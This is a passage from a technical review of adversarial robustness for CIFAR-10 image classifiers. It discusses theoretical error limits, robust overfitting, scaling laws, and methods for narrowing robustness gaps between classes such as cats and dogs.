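*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes. The classifier may choose its answers at random, and qᵢ is the probability that it classifies image i correctly under the worst attack. If an attacker can turn several images from different classes into the same picture, their probabilities can total at most 1. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation, then finds the probabilities with the highest average within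 these limits.

An attacker may be able to make any two of three images, a cat, a dog and a frog, identical. If the attacker can't make all three identical at once, the classifier can guess at random between the two possible classes and be right half the time. If the attacker can, the classifier can be right only a third of the time on average. Limits calculated for separate class pairs can miss this kind of interaction. When Dai and colleagues combined the limits for all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the result was much looser than the limit from all ten classes together.

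Current methods fall far short of these limits. On CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean norm, the best models had a certified error (an upper bound) of 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, although the lowest possible error on the training images is zero at both. When error was measured with attacks on a three-class problem (airplanes, birds and ships), TRADES couldn't get it much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. Removing the images that even the best classifier must get wrong under attack didn't help either, and at a budget of 3 it raised the training error from 57% to 64%.

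These limits apply to a finite set of images and can rise as the set grows, because more images create more chances of a conflict. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a Euclidean budget of 3, the lowest possible error was 8.8% with 1,000 training images per digit and 11.0% with the full training set. A limit of zero for the CIFAR-10 training set therefore doesn't guarantee a limit of zero for all photographs of cats and dogs.

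### The closest pairs are not cats and dogs

Dai and colleagues also computed the limit for each pair of classes. Only a few pairs had a high forced error. In MNIST, at a Euclidean budget of 3, these were the digits 4 and 9, and the digits 7 and 9. In CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4, birds and deer had the highest forced error, followed by birds and frogs, and deer and frogs. Cats and dogs, the best-known weak pair, were not among the pairs with a high forced error.

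A budget of 4 is eight times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for the Euclidean norm. At the usual budgets the forced error is zero for every pair, so it can't explain why an attacker can get a cat classified as a dog more easily than as a truck.

The average distances point the same way. The next table compares the average Euclidean distance from images of each class to the nearest image of another class, as Dai and colleagues measured it, with the robust accuracy that Tian and colleagues found after PGD training:

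| Class | Distance to nearest other class | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 8.22 | 36.7% |
| Bird | 8.48 | 39.1% |
| Frog | 8.72 | 57.4% |
| Airplane | 8.96 | 63.8% |
| Ship | 9.23 | 63.1% |
| Cat | 9.93 | 25.3% |
| Dog | 10.04 | 38.6% |
| Horse | 10.05 | 59.5% |
| Automobile | 10.84 | 71.6% |
| Truck | 10.91 | 66.8% |

Classes that are farther from other classes tend to be somewhat more robust to attack, with a rank correlation of about 0.54, although the two columns use different norms. Deer and birds are both close to other classes and weak under attack. But cats are by far the weakest class, even though they are farther from other classes than airplanes or ships are.

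Pixel distance probably depends heavily on brightness, contrast and background, which makes it a poor measure of how many features two classes share.

### Fitting the training images but not new ones

A network with a standard architecture can represent a robust classifier for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a WideResNet with access to the test images and their labels. It reached 99.99% robust accuracy, which doesn't measure performance on unseen images but does mean that no class pair, including cat to dog, can be open to the attack they used.

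The same architecture, given ordinary adversarial training without the test images, labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The gap was much smaller on unaltered images, where it labelled 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images correctly. Much of the network's resistance to attacks was limited to the images it had trained on.

They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Most of this came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, since robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%. With plain adversarial training, dropout didn't improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

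### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple case with two classes, which Bhagoji and colleagues restate and extend. Each input is a list of d numbers. One class has the average μ and the other has −μ, and every number also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. If the attacker may change each number by up to β, then in a setting with little noise relative to the distance between the classes, the n that robust learning needs lies between

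C · β² · d / log d and C′ · β² · d

where C and C′ are constants. These are the bounds as Bhagoji and colleagues give them, and their own analysis closes the gap between the two.

An invented example shows where the extra demand comes from. Let d be 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let the entries of μ have a typical size of 0.19. The learner averages its examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each number by 0.044, less than a quarter of 0.19. The expected errors are roughly:

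| Training examples | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 0.03% |

When a classifier learns from one example, its weights are mostly noise. This does little harm without an attack, because the noise largely cancels out over the input's 3,072 numbers. But an attacker can push every number in the direction that its weight makes harmful, so the effects of the noise add up. More examples shrink the noise. A learner that knew μ would make almost no errors with or without an attack, so a robust classifier exists however few examples there are.

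The example also suggests why similar classes are the most vulnerable. If the two averages are 29% closer together, a learner with four examples gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong instead of 4%, and it needs about 18 examples to get back to 4%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which may be enough to separate cats from trucks under attack but too few to separate cats from dogs.

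Photographs don't follow this simple model, so this remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to add training images of only cats and dogs, and measure whether attacks between the two classes succeed less often.

### Training for too long

Longer training can make the problem worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network's robust error on test images during adversarial training, using 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The error fell to 43.2% soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting.

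Stopping training early is an easy remedy. The original PGD training matched the best methods of the time when the network was taken from an earlier point in training, which suggests that some of the apparent progress of newer methods came from when their training stopped. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between results on training and test images for TRADES, so the difficulty isn't specific to one training objective.

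The 8.2-point rise is an average over all classes. Similar pairs could account for most of it if the network memorises individual cats and dogs once it has learned all the features that reliably separate them. Comparing robust confusion matrices from the best and final versions of the same network would test this without extra training.

### What more compute and data can buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with scale. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic artificial images, one of the formulas is

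L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters stand for constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Less realistic images raise E, so a larger dataset can't fully make up for poor image quality.

The formulas helped the researchers choose better combinations of network and dataset size. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters. Their largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The current robust accuracy record, 75.28%, is only about 1.5 percentage points higher.

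Further scaling looks much less promising. The formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect artificial images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹. They estimate that 10³⁰ operations would take 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

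The 90% figure comes from a fragile extrapolation over nearly nine orders of magnitude. It assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout, so it is a forecast for scaling up current practice, not a limit for any classifier. It is also an average over classes, so the figure for cats could be much lower.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the ceiling has a cause outside the formulas by examining the 2,629 test images that their best model mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions.

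On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they also got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 28% of the model's errors and 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

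An invalid image isn't a genuine adversarial example. If an attack changes an image of a cat so that people see a dog, a classifier that labels it a dog makes no real mistake.

The human figure is a rough estimate. All three people belonged to the research team, and they mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the unaltered originals, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The attacker also targeted the network, not the people. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

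In these results, a change of 0.031 can turn a cat into something that people call a dog, even though Yang and colleagues found that the nearest images of different classes are 0.212 apart. This is probably because they measured distances only between images in the dataset. A blurry cat may be far from every dog in CIFAR-10 but close to a picture outside the dataset that people would call a dog. The separation test on a finite dataset therefore gives too optimistic a limit.

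The counts of invalid images combine all classes, so it is unclear how much of this applies to cats. If cats made up 16% of the model's errors, as in 2021, the model would have mislabelled about 420 of the 1,000 attacked cats. If the invalid share were the same for cats as for other classes, about 115 of those 420 images would be invalid, leaving roughly 300 errors on images people can still recognise as cats.

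The invalid share could well be higher for cats, because a small change may make a blurry cat look like a dog but not like a truck. Sorting the 727 invalid images by true class and by the class people saw would show how much of the cat-to-dog rate a better classifier could remove.

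## How an averaged training loss moves errors between classes

Adversarial training minimises the average loss over all training images. If a change to the network makes it resist attacks on ten more automobiles but fail on six more cats, the average improves and training keeps the change. Minimising the average can therefore make the network more robust on one class while adding errors in another. This might explain why attacks succeed more often on cats than on dogs, even though cats look as much like dogs as dogs look like cats.

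Errors in one class are traded for errors in another only when a network can't do well on every class at once. The WideResNet that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images made almost no errors in any class, so there was no trade-off. On new images, where robust features and training data are limited, a network may make fewer errors in one class only by making more in another.

### A narrow class and a wide class

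In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues studied this trade-off between classes using a data model with two equally common classes. Each input is a list of d numbers. In class −1, each number has mean −η and standard deviation σ. In class +1, the mean is η and the standard deviation is Kσ, where K is greater than 1. Class +1 is harder because its inputs are more spread out, so more of them fall among those of class −1.

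The classifier is linear. All d numbers are equally informative, so the best classifier adds them up with equal weight and compares the total with a threshold. Ordinary and adversarial training differ only in where they put that threshold.

An attacker with a budget ε smaller than η moves every number in a class +1 input down by ε, and every number in a class −1 input up by ε. Minimising the error under attack is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error for two classes whose centres are ε closer to zero. The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives the errors that the resulting classifier makes on unaltered inputs:

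error on class −1 = Φ( B − K·√(B² + q) − √d·ε/σ )

error on class +1 = Φ( −K·B + √(B² + q) − √d·ε/(Kσ) )

Here B = 2√d(η − ε) / ((K² − 1)σ), q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting ε to zero gives the errors after ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowers the narrow class's clean error and raises the wide class's.

Errors under attack can shift the same way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each input is a single number. The narrow class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the wide class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and ε is 1. The classifier labels inputs below a threshold t as narrow and inputs above it as wide.

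Without an attack, the average error is lowest where the two bell curves have the same height. That condition works out as 3t² + 20t + 12 = 8 ln 2, which gives t = −0.34. An attack moves the centre of the narrow class up to −1 and that of the wide class down to 1. The curves then meet where 3t² + 10t + 3 = 8 ln 2, at t = 0.24. For any threshold, the errors under attack are

narrow class: 1 − Φ(t + 1)

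wide class: Φ((t − 1)/2)

and the clean errors are 1 − Φ(t + 2) and Φ((t − 2)/2). The two thresholds compare as follows:

| | t = −0.34 (least clean error) | t = 0.24 (least attacked error) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, narrow class | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Clean error, wide class | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Attacked error, narrow class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Attacked error, wide class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Attacked error, average | 25.3% | 23.0% |

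The second threshold is better on average, yet attacks from the wide class to the narrow one now succeed 35.2% of the time instead of 25.1%. Around the old threshold, attacked inputs of the narrow class are about twice as dense as those of the wide class, so moving the threshold up by 0.1 corrects errors on about 3.1% of the narrow class and adds errors on about 1.6% of the wide class. Minimising the average error raises the threshold to 0.24, where the two densities are equal.

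### How far CIFAR-10 follows the model

Xu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18. These are the error rates for two hard classes and two easy ones, with PGD at 8/255 as the attack:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Attacked error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
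| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training reduced error under attack by 65.7 percentage points for automobiles but only 17.3 for cats. It also lowered clean accuracy much more for cats (23.5 points) than for ships (2.9).

The hard classes behave as the theorem predicts, but the easy ones don't. In the model, adversarial training lowers the clean error of the easy class, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the clean error of both vehicle classes. It also didn't make cats easier to attack than they were in the undefended network. The model's classifier can only move a threshold, while a deep network also changes the features it uses. So the theorem shows that an averaged loss can produce a gap between classes on balanced data, but not how much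 of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from averaging.

### Larger training budgets

In the illustration, a larger training budget moves the threshold further towards the wide class. If the attacker's budget stays at 1, training with a budget of 0.5 gives error rates under attack of 17.9% for the narrow class and 29.4% for the wide one. Both lie between the rates for training budgets of 0 and 1.

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, looked for this effect in real networks. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and attacked them with budgets of 16/255 and 20/255. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 under one-step FGSM at 16/255 was:

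| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training against stronger attacks raised average robust accuracy by 12 points but lowered it on cats, one of the weak classes, from 12.0% to 7.8%, so attacks on cats succeeded more often.

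Ma and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier on two normally distributed classes, the variance in error between classes grows with the training budget. They assume that the training budget is no larger than the attacker's and that the class with the higher attacked error has at least as large a variance as the other. They explain the result using the special case of equal variances. In that case, the error gap can only come from one class being more common, because two equally common classes with equal variances are mirror images of each other and would have equal errors. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so unequal spread, as in the model of Xu and colleagues, is the more relevant explanation.

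Their experiments support the trend under every attack they tried, but its interpretation depends on how the spread between classes is measured. Under 20-step PGD at 16/255, a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 4/255 labelled only 3.5% of images correctly, so its classes had little room to differ. Training at 16/255 raised this to 22.5%. The variance between classes grew nearly thirteenfold, but the standard deviation fell from about 90% of the average accuracy to 50%. For the ResNet-50 under FGSM, that percentage rose from 39% to 48%. Absolute and relative gaps diverged in the same way in the models that Shah and colleagues scored. The falling accuracy on cats is therefore better evidence of a trade between classes than the growing variance.

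All of these test budgets are at least twice the usual 8/255, and none is smaller than the training budget. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to cats when training covers larger changes than the attacker can make.

### Giving weak classes more weight: FRL

If averaging causes the gap, giving weak classes more weight should narrow it. In the illustration, counting errors on the wide class twice closes the gap. The threshold moves to −0.33, where attacks succeed against 25.2% of each class. Error falls by ten points on the wide class and rises by 14 on the narrow class, so the average error rises by 2.3 points. For real networks, the question is whether a method can help weak classes with less harm to strong ones.

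Xu and colleagues proposed the first such method, fair robust learning (FRL). It starts from a network that has already had adversarial training and sets aside 300 images per class to measure each class's errors. It treats natural error and boundary error separately, following the split that underlies TRADES. For each kind of error, a class receives an extra weight φ, which changes from round to round:

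φᵢ ← φᵢ + α · (Rᵢ − R − τ)

Rᵢ is the error of class i, R is the average error over all classes, τ is the excess over that average that the method tolerates (5 or 7 percentage points), and α sets how fast the class weights change. After PGD training, the average natural error was 15.5% and that of the worst class was 33.8%. With τ at 5 points, the worst class is 13.3 points over the limit. With α at 0.05, its weight grows by about 0.007 in the first round and keeps growing as long as the class stays over the limit.

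Extra weight on boundary error alone didn't make a class more robust. When Xu and colleagues raised this weight for deer to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, fewer deer lay within the attacker's reach of the boundary, but the network misclassified more of them without any attack. They therefore added a second rule, called remargin, that gives weak classes a larger perturbation budget during training:

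εᵢ ← εᵢ · exp( α · (Bᵢ − τ) )

where Bᵢ is the boundary error of class i. A ceiling of 16/255 keeps the budget from growing too far. For deer, a larger budget lowered the boundary error without raising the natural error. This needn't contradict Ma and colleagues, who raised the budget for all classes at once and so gave weak classes no advantage over strong ones.

With the 5-point limit, FRL gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10, again under PGD at 8/255:

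| Training | Clean, average | Attacked, average | Attacked, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.5% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, budgets only | 83.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Compared with PGD training, the full FRL method improves accuracy under attack both on the worst class and on average. But FRL also uses a TRADES-style loss and larger perturbation budgets, which help the average regardless of how the method treats the classes. Against TRADES, the stricter comparison, FRL gains 8.1 points on the worst class and loses 3.4 on average.

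### WAT and CFA

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, objected that FRL and similar methods give up too much average robustness by trying to make all classes equal. Their own method, worst-class adversarial training, aims to lower the loss of whichever class is currently worst. It weights each class by its record so far:

wₖ = exp(η · Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(η · Sⱼ)

Sₖ is the sum of the losses of class k on held-out images over all previous passes through the data, and η controls how strongly Sₖ affects the weights. Suppose η is 0.1, and cats have a loss of 2 and automobiles a loss of 1 in every pass. After ten passes, cats have 2.7 times the weight of automobiles, and after twenty they have 7.4 times. The ratio stops growing once the two losses are equal. WAT also includes the overall average as an extra class, so that the average can't drop out of the training entirely.

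To show how hard it is to choose weights by hand, Li and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and varied the weight of its weakest class. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Some of that gain came from restoring the class to its normal weight, since an equal share among ten classes is 0.10 and the class started at half that. Raising the weight further, from 0.15 to 0.25, lowered both worst-class and average robust accuracy.

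CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training), also from 2023, adjusts the training settings for each class instead of targeting the worst one. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes CFA as training a network from scratch, measuring each class's robust accuracy on held-out images, and using the results to reset that class's perturbation budget and regularisation strength. CFA also changes how training averages the weights of successive versions of the network. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), CFA improves performance on the worst class while maintaining average performance.

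### CODAT: weights from a formula

Zhi and colleagues criticise FRL, WAT and CFA for setting the class weights with rules of thumb, in a step separate from the training of the network. In their own method, CODAT (also called CODA), an imaginary opponent picks the class weights that make the total loss as high as possible, and the network minimises that total. The opponent may not stray too far from equal weights. With C classes, the limit is

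Σₖ (pₖ − 1/C)² / (1/C) ≤ η

where pₖ is the weight of class k. A short calculation then gives the opponent's best choice:

pₖ = (1/C) · ( 1 + √η · (Rₖ − R̄) / s )

Here Rₖ is the loss of class k under attack, R̄ is the average of these losses, and s is their standard deviation. Substituting the weights into the total loss gives R̄ + √η · s. CODAT therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty for differences between classes. Ma and colleagues had already proposed a penalty of this kind, based on the variance.

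Zhi and colleagues found that η = 0.3 worked best for a ResNet-18. Using the class accuracies that Tian and colleagues measured after PGD training in place of the losses gives a rough estimate of the resulting class weights. Cats are 1.8 standard deviations worse than the average and automobiles 1.3 better, so cats would get about 20% of the total weight and automobiles 3%, instead of 10% each.

For a WideResNet, the best value was 0.8. The same calculation then gives cats a weight of 26% and automobiles a weight slightly below zero, so training would raise the loss on automobiles. The method's definition rules out negative weights, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Real losses may be distributed differently, and the weights fluctuate because CODAT computes them from batches of 128 images, or about 13 per class.

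### ABSLD: softer labels for strong classes

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the labels of training images instead of their weights, which set how much each image counts. A normal training label is 100% for the correct class. A soft label might be 80% for the correct class, with the rest divided among the others, and it pushes the network less strongly toward the correct class.

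They first tested the idea with fixed labels. They trained one ResNet-18 on labels that gave the correct class a probability of 80%, and another on labels that gave it 95% in hard classes and 65% in easy ones. With the second set of labels, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% for one of the two hardest classes and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the other. Average robust accuracy barely changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

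Their full method, ABSLD, takes its soft labels from a larger network, the teacher, which has already had adversarial training. A setting called temperature controls how soft each label is. Suppose the teacher gives a picture 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for frog. At a temperature of 0.5, the label becomes 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, it becomes 47%, 33% and 19%. After each pass through the data, ABSLD changes the temperature τₖ of class k:

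τₖ ← τₖ − 0.1 · (Rₖ − R̄) / maxⱼ |Rⱼ − R̄|

Classes with a higher loss than average get sharper labels, and the others get softer ones. The temperature of the class furthest from the average changes by 0.1 on each pass. If that class were always cat, its temperature would fall from 1 to the permitted minimum of 0.5 in five passes. Clean and attacked images have separate temperatures.

### Comparing the methods under one attack

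Two comparisons tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at 8/255. They share the basic setup but not all training details, so the columns from one comparison are best read separately from those of the other:

| Training | Zhi and colleagues: average | Zhi and colleagues: worst class | Zhao and colleagues: average | Zhao and colleagues: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
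| PGD training | 47.0% | 18.8% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 49.5% | 24.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| FRL | 46.1% | 26.4% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| CFA | – | – | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| WAT | 46.8% | 30.9% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| CODAT | 46.6% | 32.3% | – | – |
| RSLAD | – | – | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | – | – | 50.3% | 31.0% |

RSLAD trains with a teacher as ABSLD does but doesn't adjust the labels by class, so it is the natural baseline for ABSLD. FRL, WAT and the version of CFA tested here build on the TRADES loss.

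Compared with plain PGD training, FRL, WAT and CODAT raise the worst class's accuracy by 8 to 14 points and leave average accuracy almost unchanged. TRADES has a higher average than PGD training, and the three methods fall 1.6 to 3.4 points below it. WAT is meant to preserve more of the average than FRL, but it does so only in the comparison with PGD training, and only by 0.7 points.

CFA is the exception, with an average 2.2 points above that of TRADES. But its worst class gains only 0.8 points, and its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 81.5% to 78.6%. ABSLD improves the worst class by 5.5 points over RSLAD and lowers the average by 1.0 point. Much of ABSLD's high average comes from the teacher. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted soft labels without a teacher, the average was 46.1% and the worst class 25.7%, compared with 47.2% and 18.0% for uniformly soft labels.

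Small differences in the worst-class columns don't mean much. A figure of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and results for the same method differ by up to two points between the two research groups. CODAT leads WAT by 1.4 points on this network. With a WideResNet, it leads by 3.1 points (33.4% against 30.3%) while both methods average about 50%, which is somewhat stronger evidence for CODAT.

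The results support the idea that averaging causes part of the gap, because changing the objective with the same data and network nearly doubled worst-class robust accuracy in some cases. But no method closed the gap, and even with CODAT the worst class is 14 points below the average. In the two-class illustration, the right weights make the classes equal, so something other than the weights must also be lowering accuracy on cats. A shortage of robust features or training examples would do this, since increasing a class's weight adds neither.

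### What the strong classes lose

*DAFA* (2024) objects that earlier methods help weak classes, such as cats, by restricting the learning of the other classes.

In the table, CODAT's average robust accuracy is 2.95 points lower than that of TRADES, or 29.5 points summed over the ten classes. The class that was weakest under TRADES gained at least 7.8 points, so the other nine together lost at least 37, or about four each. By this rough calculation, CODAT loses nearly five images in other classes for every extra image it classifies correctly under attack in the weakest class. ABSLD has a better ratio when compared with RSLAD, losing a little under three images for each one gained. Other weak classes may have gained too, in which case the strong ones lost even more.

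Zhi and colleagues reply that strong classes lose only a little accuracy while cats and deer improve substantially, but they acknowledge the trade-off. As they increased η, average robust accuracy fell throughout, while the worst class first improved and then got worse. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) argues that the loss of accuracy depends on how one applies the remedy. In its experiments, two passes of extra training on an existing robust network greatly reduced the differences between classes without much loss of average accuracy.

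According to Zhao and colleagues, ABSLD improves all four of the hardest classes rather than improving one at the expense of its neighbours. They also combined it with class weights and class-specific budgets, which raised the worst class from 31.0% to 35.0% but lowered the average from 50.3% to 49.2%. They conclude that the trade-off between overall robustness and fairness persists.

Some of the scores that researchers use to judge this trade make it look better than it is. Zhi and colleagues calculate a fairness elasticity coefficient from the relative gain in the worst class and the relative loss in the average:

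FEC = exp(relative gain of worst class) / exp(relative loss of average)

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, CODAT raised the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%. This gain of one image counts as a 100% improvement and produces a coefficient of 2.81, the highest in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, where the worst class gained 13.5 points over PGD training, the coefficient is only 2.03. Li and Liu's score for WAT subtracts one relative change from the other and has the same weakness. When the worst class starts near zero, changes in the average barely affect such scores.

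Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the attacker. An attacker who can choose the source class will choose the weakest, so a defender may accept five more errors in other classes to prevent one in that class. Against an attacker who must use whatever input is available, the same change makes the classifier less safe.

### A stronger class with an open pair

With CODAT, the model still misclassifies 67.7% of attacked images from the worst class. If a perfect attacker produced that figure, the success rate for the most exposed pair in that class's row could be between 7.5% (67.7 divided by nine) and 67.7%. Class weights can't control where in this range it falls, because they multiply the loss on a cat image by the same factor whether the attack pushes it towards dog or towards ship.

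When Tian and colleagues attacked a TRADES network, it labelled 262 of 1,000 cat images correctly and 254 as dogs. Suppose reweighting raises the number of correct labels to 340. If all 78 newly correct images had previously been given labels other than "dog", the network would still label 254 cats as dogs, even though its robust accuracy on cats had risen by almost eight points. This is plausible if frogs and deer are easier to separate from cats than dogs are, since the easier improvements come first in training.

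Giving a class extra weight can also make attacks in the reverse direction easier. In the two-class illustration, doubling the weight of the wide class cut the success rate of wide-to-narrow attacks from 35.2% to 25.2%, but raised the success rate of narrow-to-wide attacks from 10.8% to 25.2%. If training shifts the boundary between cats and dogs to protect cats, some dogs will end up on the wrong side. A score for the worst class wouldn't reveal this as long as dogs remained more robust than cats.

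In *FERD*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of unevenness in small networks that learned robustness from a larger one using artificial images. Every class supplied the same share of those images, yet attacks changed the networks' predictions from class 0 to class 9 much more easily than from class 0 to other classes. These runs did not use class weights, so the result doesn't show how weights would affect this pair. Li and colleagues changed both the share of images from each class and the directions of the attacks used in training, because a larger share of class 0 images would not by itself focus training on attacks towards class 9.

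## Attacks that differ from the ones used in training

Reweighting classes changes how much each adversarial example counts, but the network can still learn only from the examples that the training attack produces. If A(x) is the altered input that the attack finds for an input x, then

L(θ, A(x), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the inputs that the training attack finds. If that attack misses the worst input within the allowed perturbations, the loss on that input stays high, and an attacker can exploit it. Attackers can also use changes outside the allowed set. For example, a max-norm budget doesn't cover rotating the image.

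### From one step to twenty

A stronger attack tends to gain most on classes that are already weak. When Tian and colleagues switched from one-step FGSM to 20-step PGD, the accuracy of their PGD-trained network fell from 41.5% to 25.3% on cats, but only from 81.2% to 71.6% on automobiles. The next table gives the drop for every class and training method, in percentage points:

| Class | PGD training | TRADES | MART | HE |
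|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Automobile | 9.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Bird | 12.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Cat | 16.2 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Deer | 17.5 | 15.2 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Dog | 10.8 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Frog | 16.5 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Horse | 13.0 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Ship | 15.4 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Truck | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| **All classes** | 13.4 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

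Automobiles lose least under every method, but weaker classes don't always lose more. Dogs, a weak class, lose less than average every time, and frogs lose more than average despite being fairly strong. On average, the four weak classes (birds, cats, deer and dogs) lose only 1.4 to 2.6 points more than the other six.

The contrast is sharper for attackers who can't see the network's weights. When they switch from computing image changes on a separate network to repeatedly querying the PGD-trained one, its accuracy falls from 68.3% to 31.4% on cats and from 78.9% to 42.7% on deer, but by only ten points on automobiles.

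Tian and colleagues suggest that many images of the weak classes lie close to the decision boundary, so a stronger attack succeeds on images that a weaker one just missed. The dog class could fit this explanation too if FGSM already succeeds on most dog images near the boundary, but nobody seems to have measured how far each class's images are from it.

### Temperature-PGD and the HE network

Some of the robustness that PGD appears to measure isn't there. PGD follows the gradient of a loss that depends on the network's class probabilities, which the network computes from its scores z:

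pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a temperature, as in ABSLD, and is normally 1. Temperature-PGD divides the scores by a smaller T when it computes the gradient, which exaggerates the differences between them. This doesn't change the network's answers, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order.

Scaling up the scores matters most for networks that spread their confidence evenly. Suppose a network gives a cat image a score of 1.0 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.8 for each of the other eight classes. Hou and colleagues showed that a wrong class's weight in the gradient depends on its probability. Dog therefore has only about 12% of the wrong classes' total weight, and the attack pushes the image toward all nine of them. If the scores are multiplied by 50, dog has about 95% of that weight, and the untargeted attack behaves almost like one aimed at dog.

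Tian and colleagues tried multiplying the scores by 2, 5, 10 and 50. These are the robust accuracies under PGD and under the most successful version of Temperature-PGD, both with 20 steps:

| Training | All: PGD | All: Temperature-PGD | Cat: PGD | Cat: Temperature-PGD | Deer: PGD | Deer: Temperature-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.1% | 51.8% | 25.3% | 25.2% | 36.7% | 33.9% |
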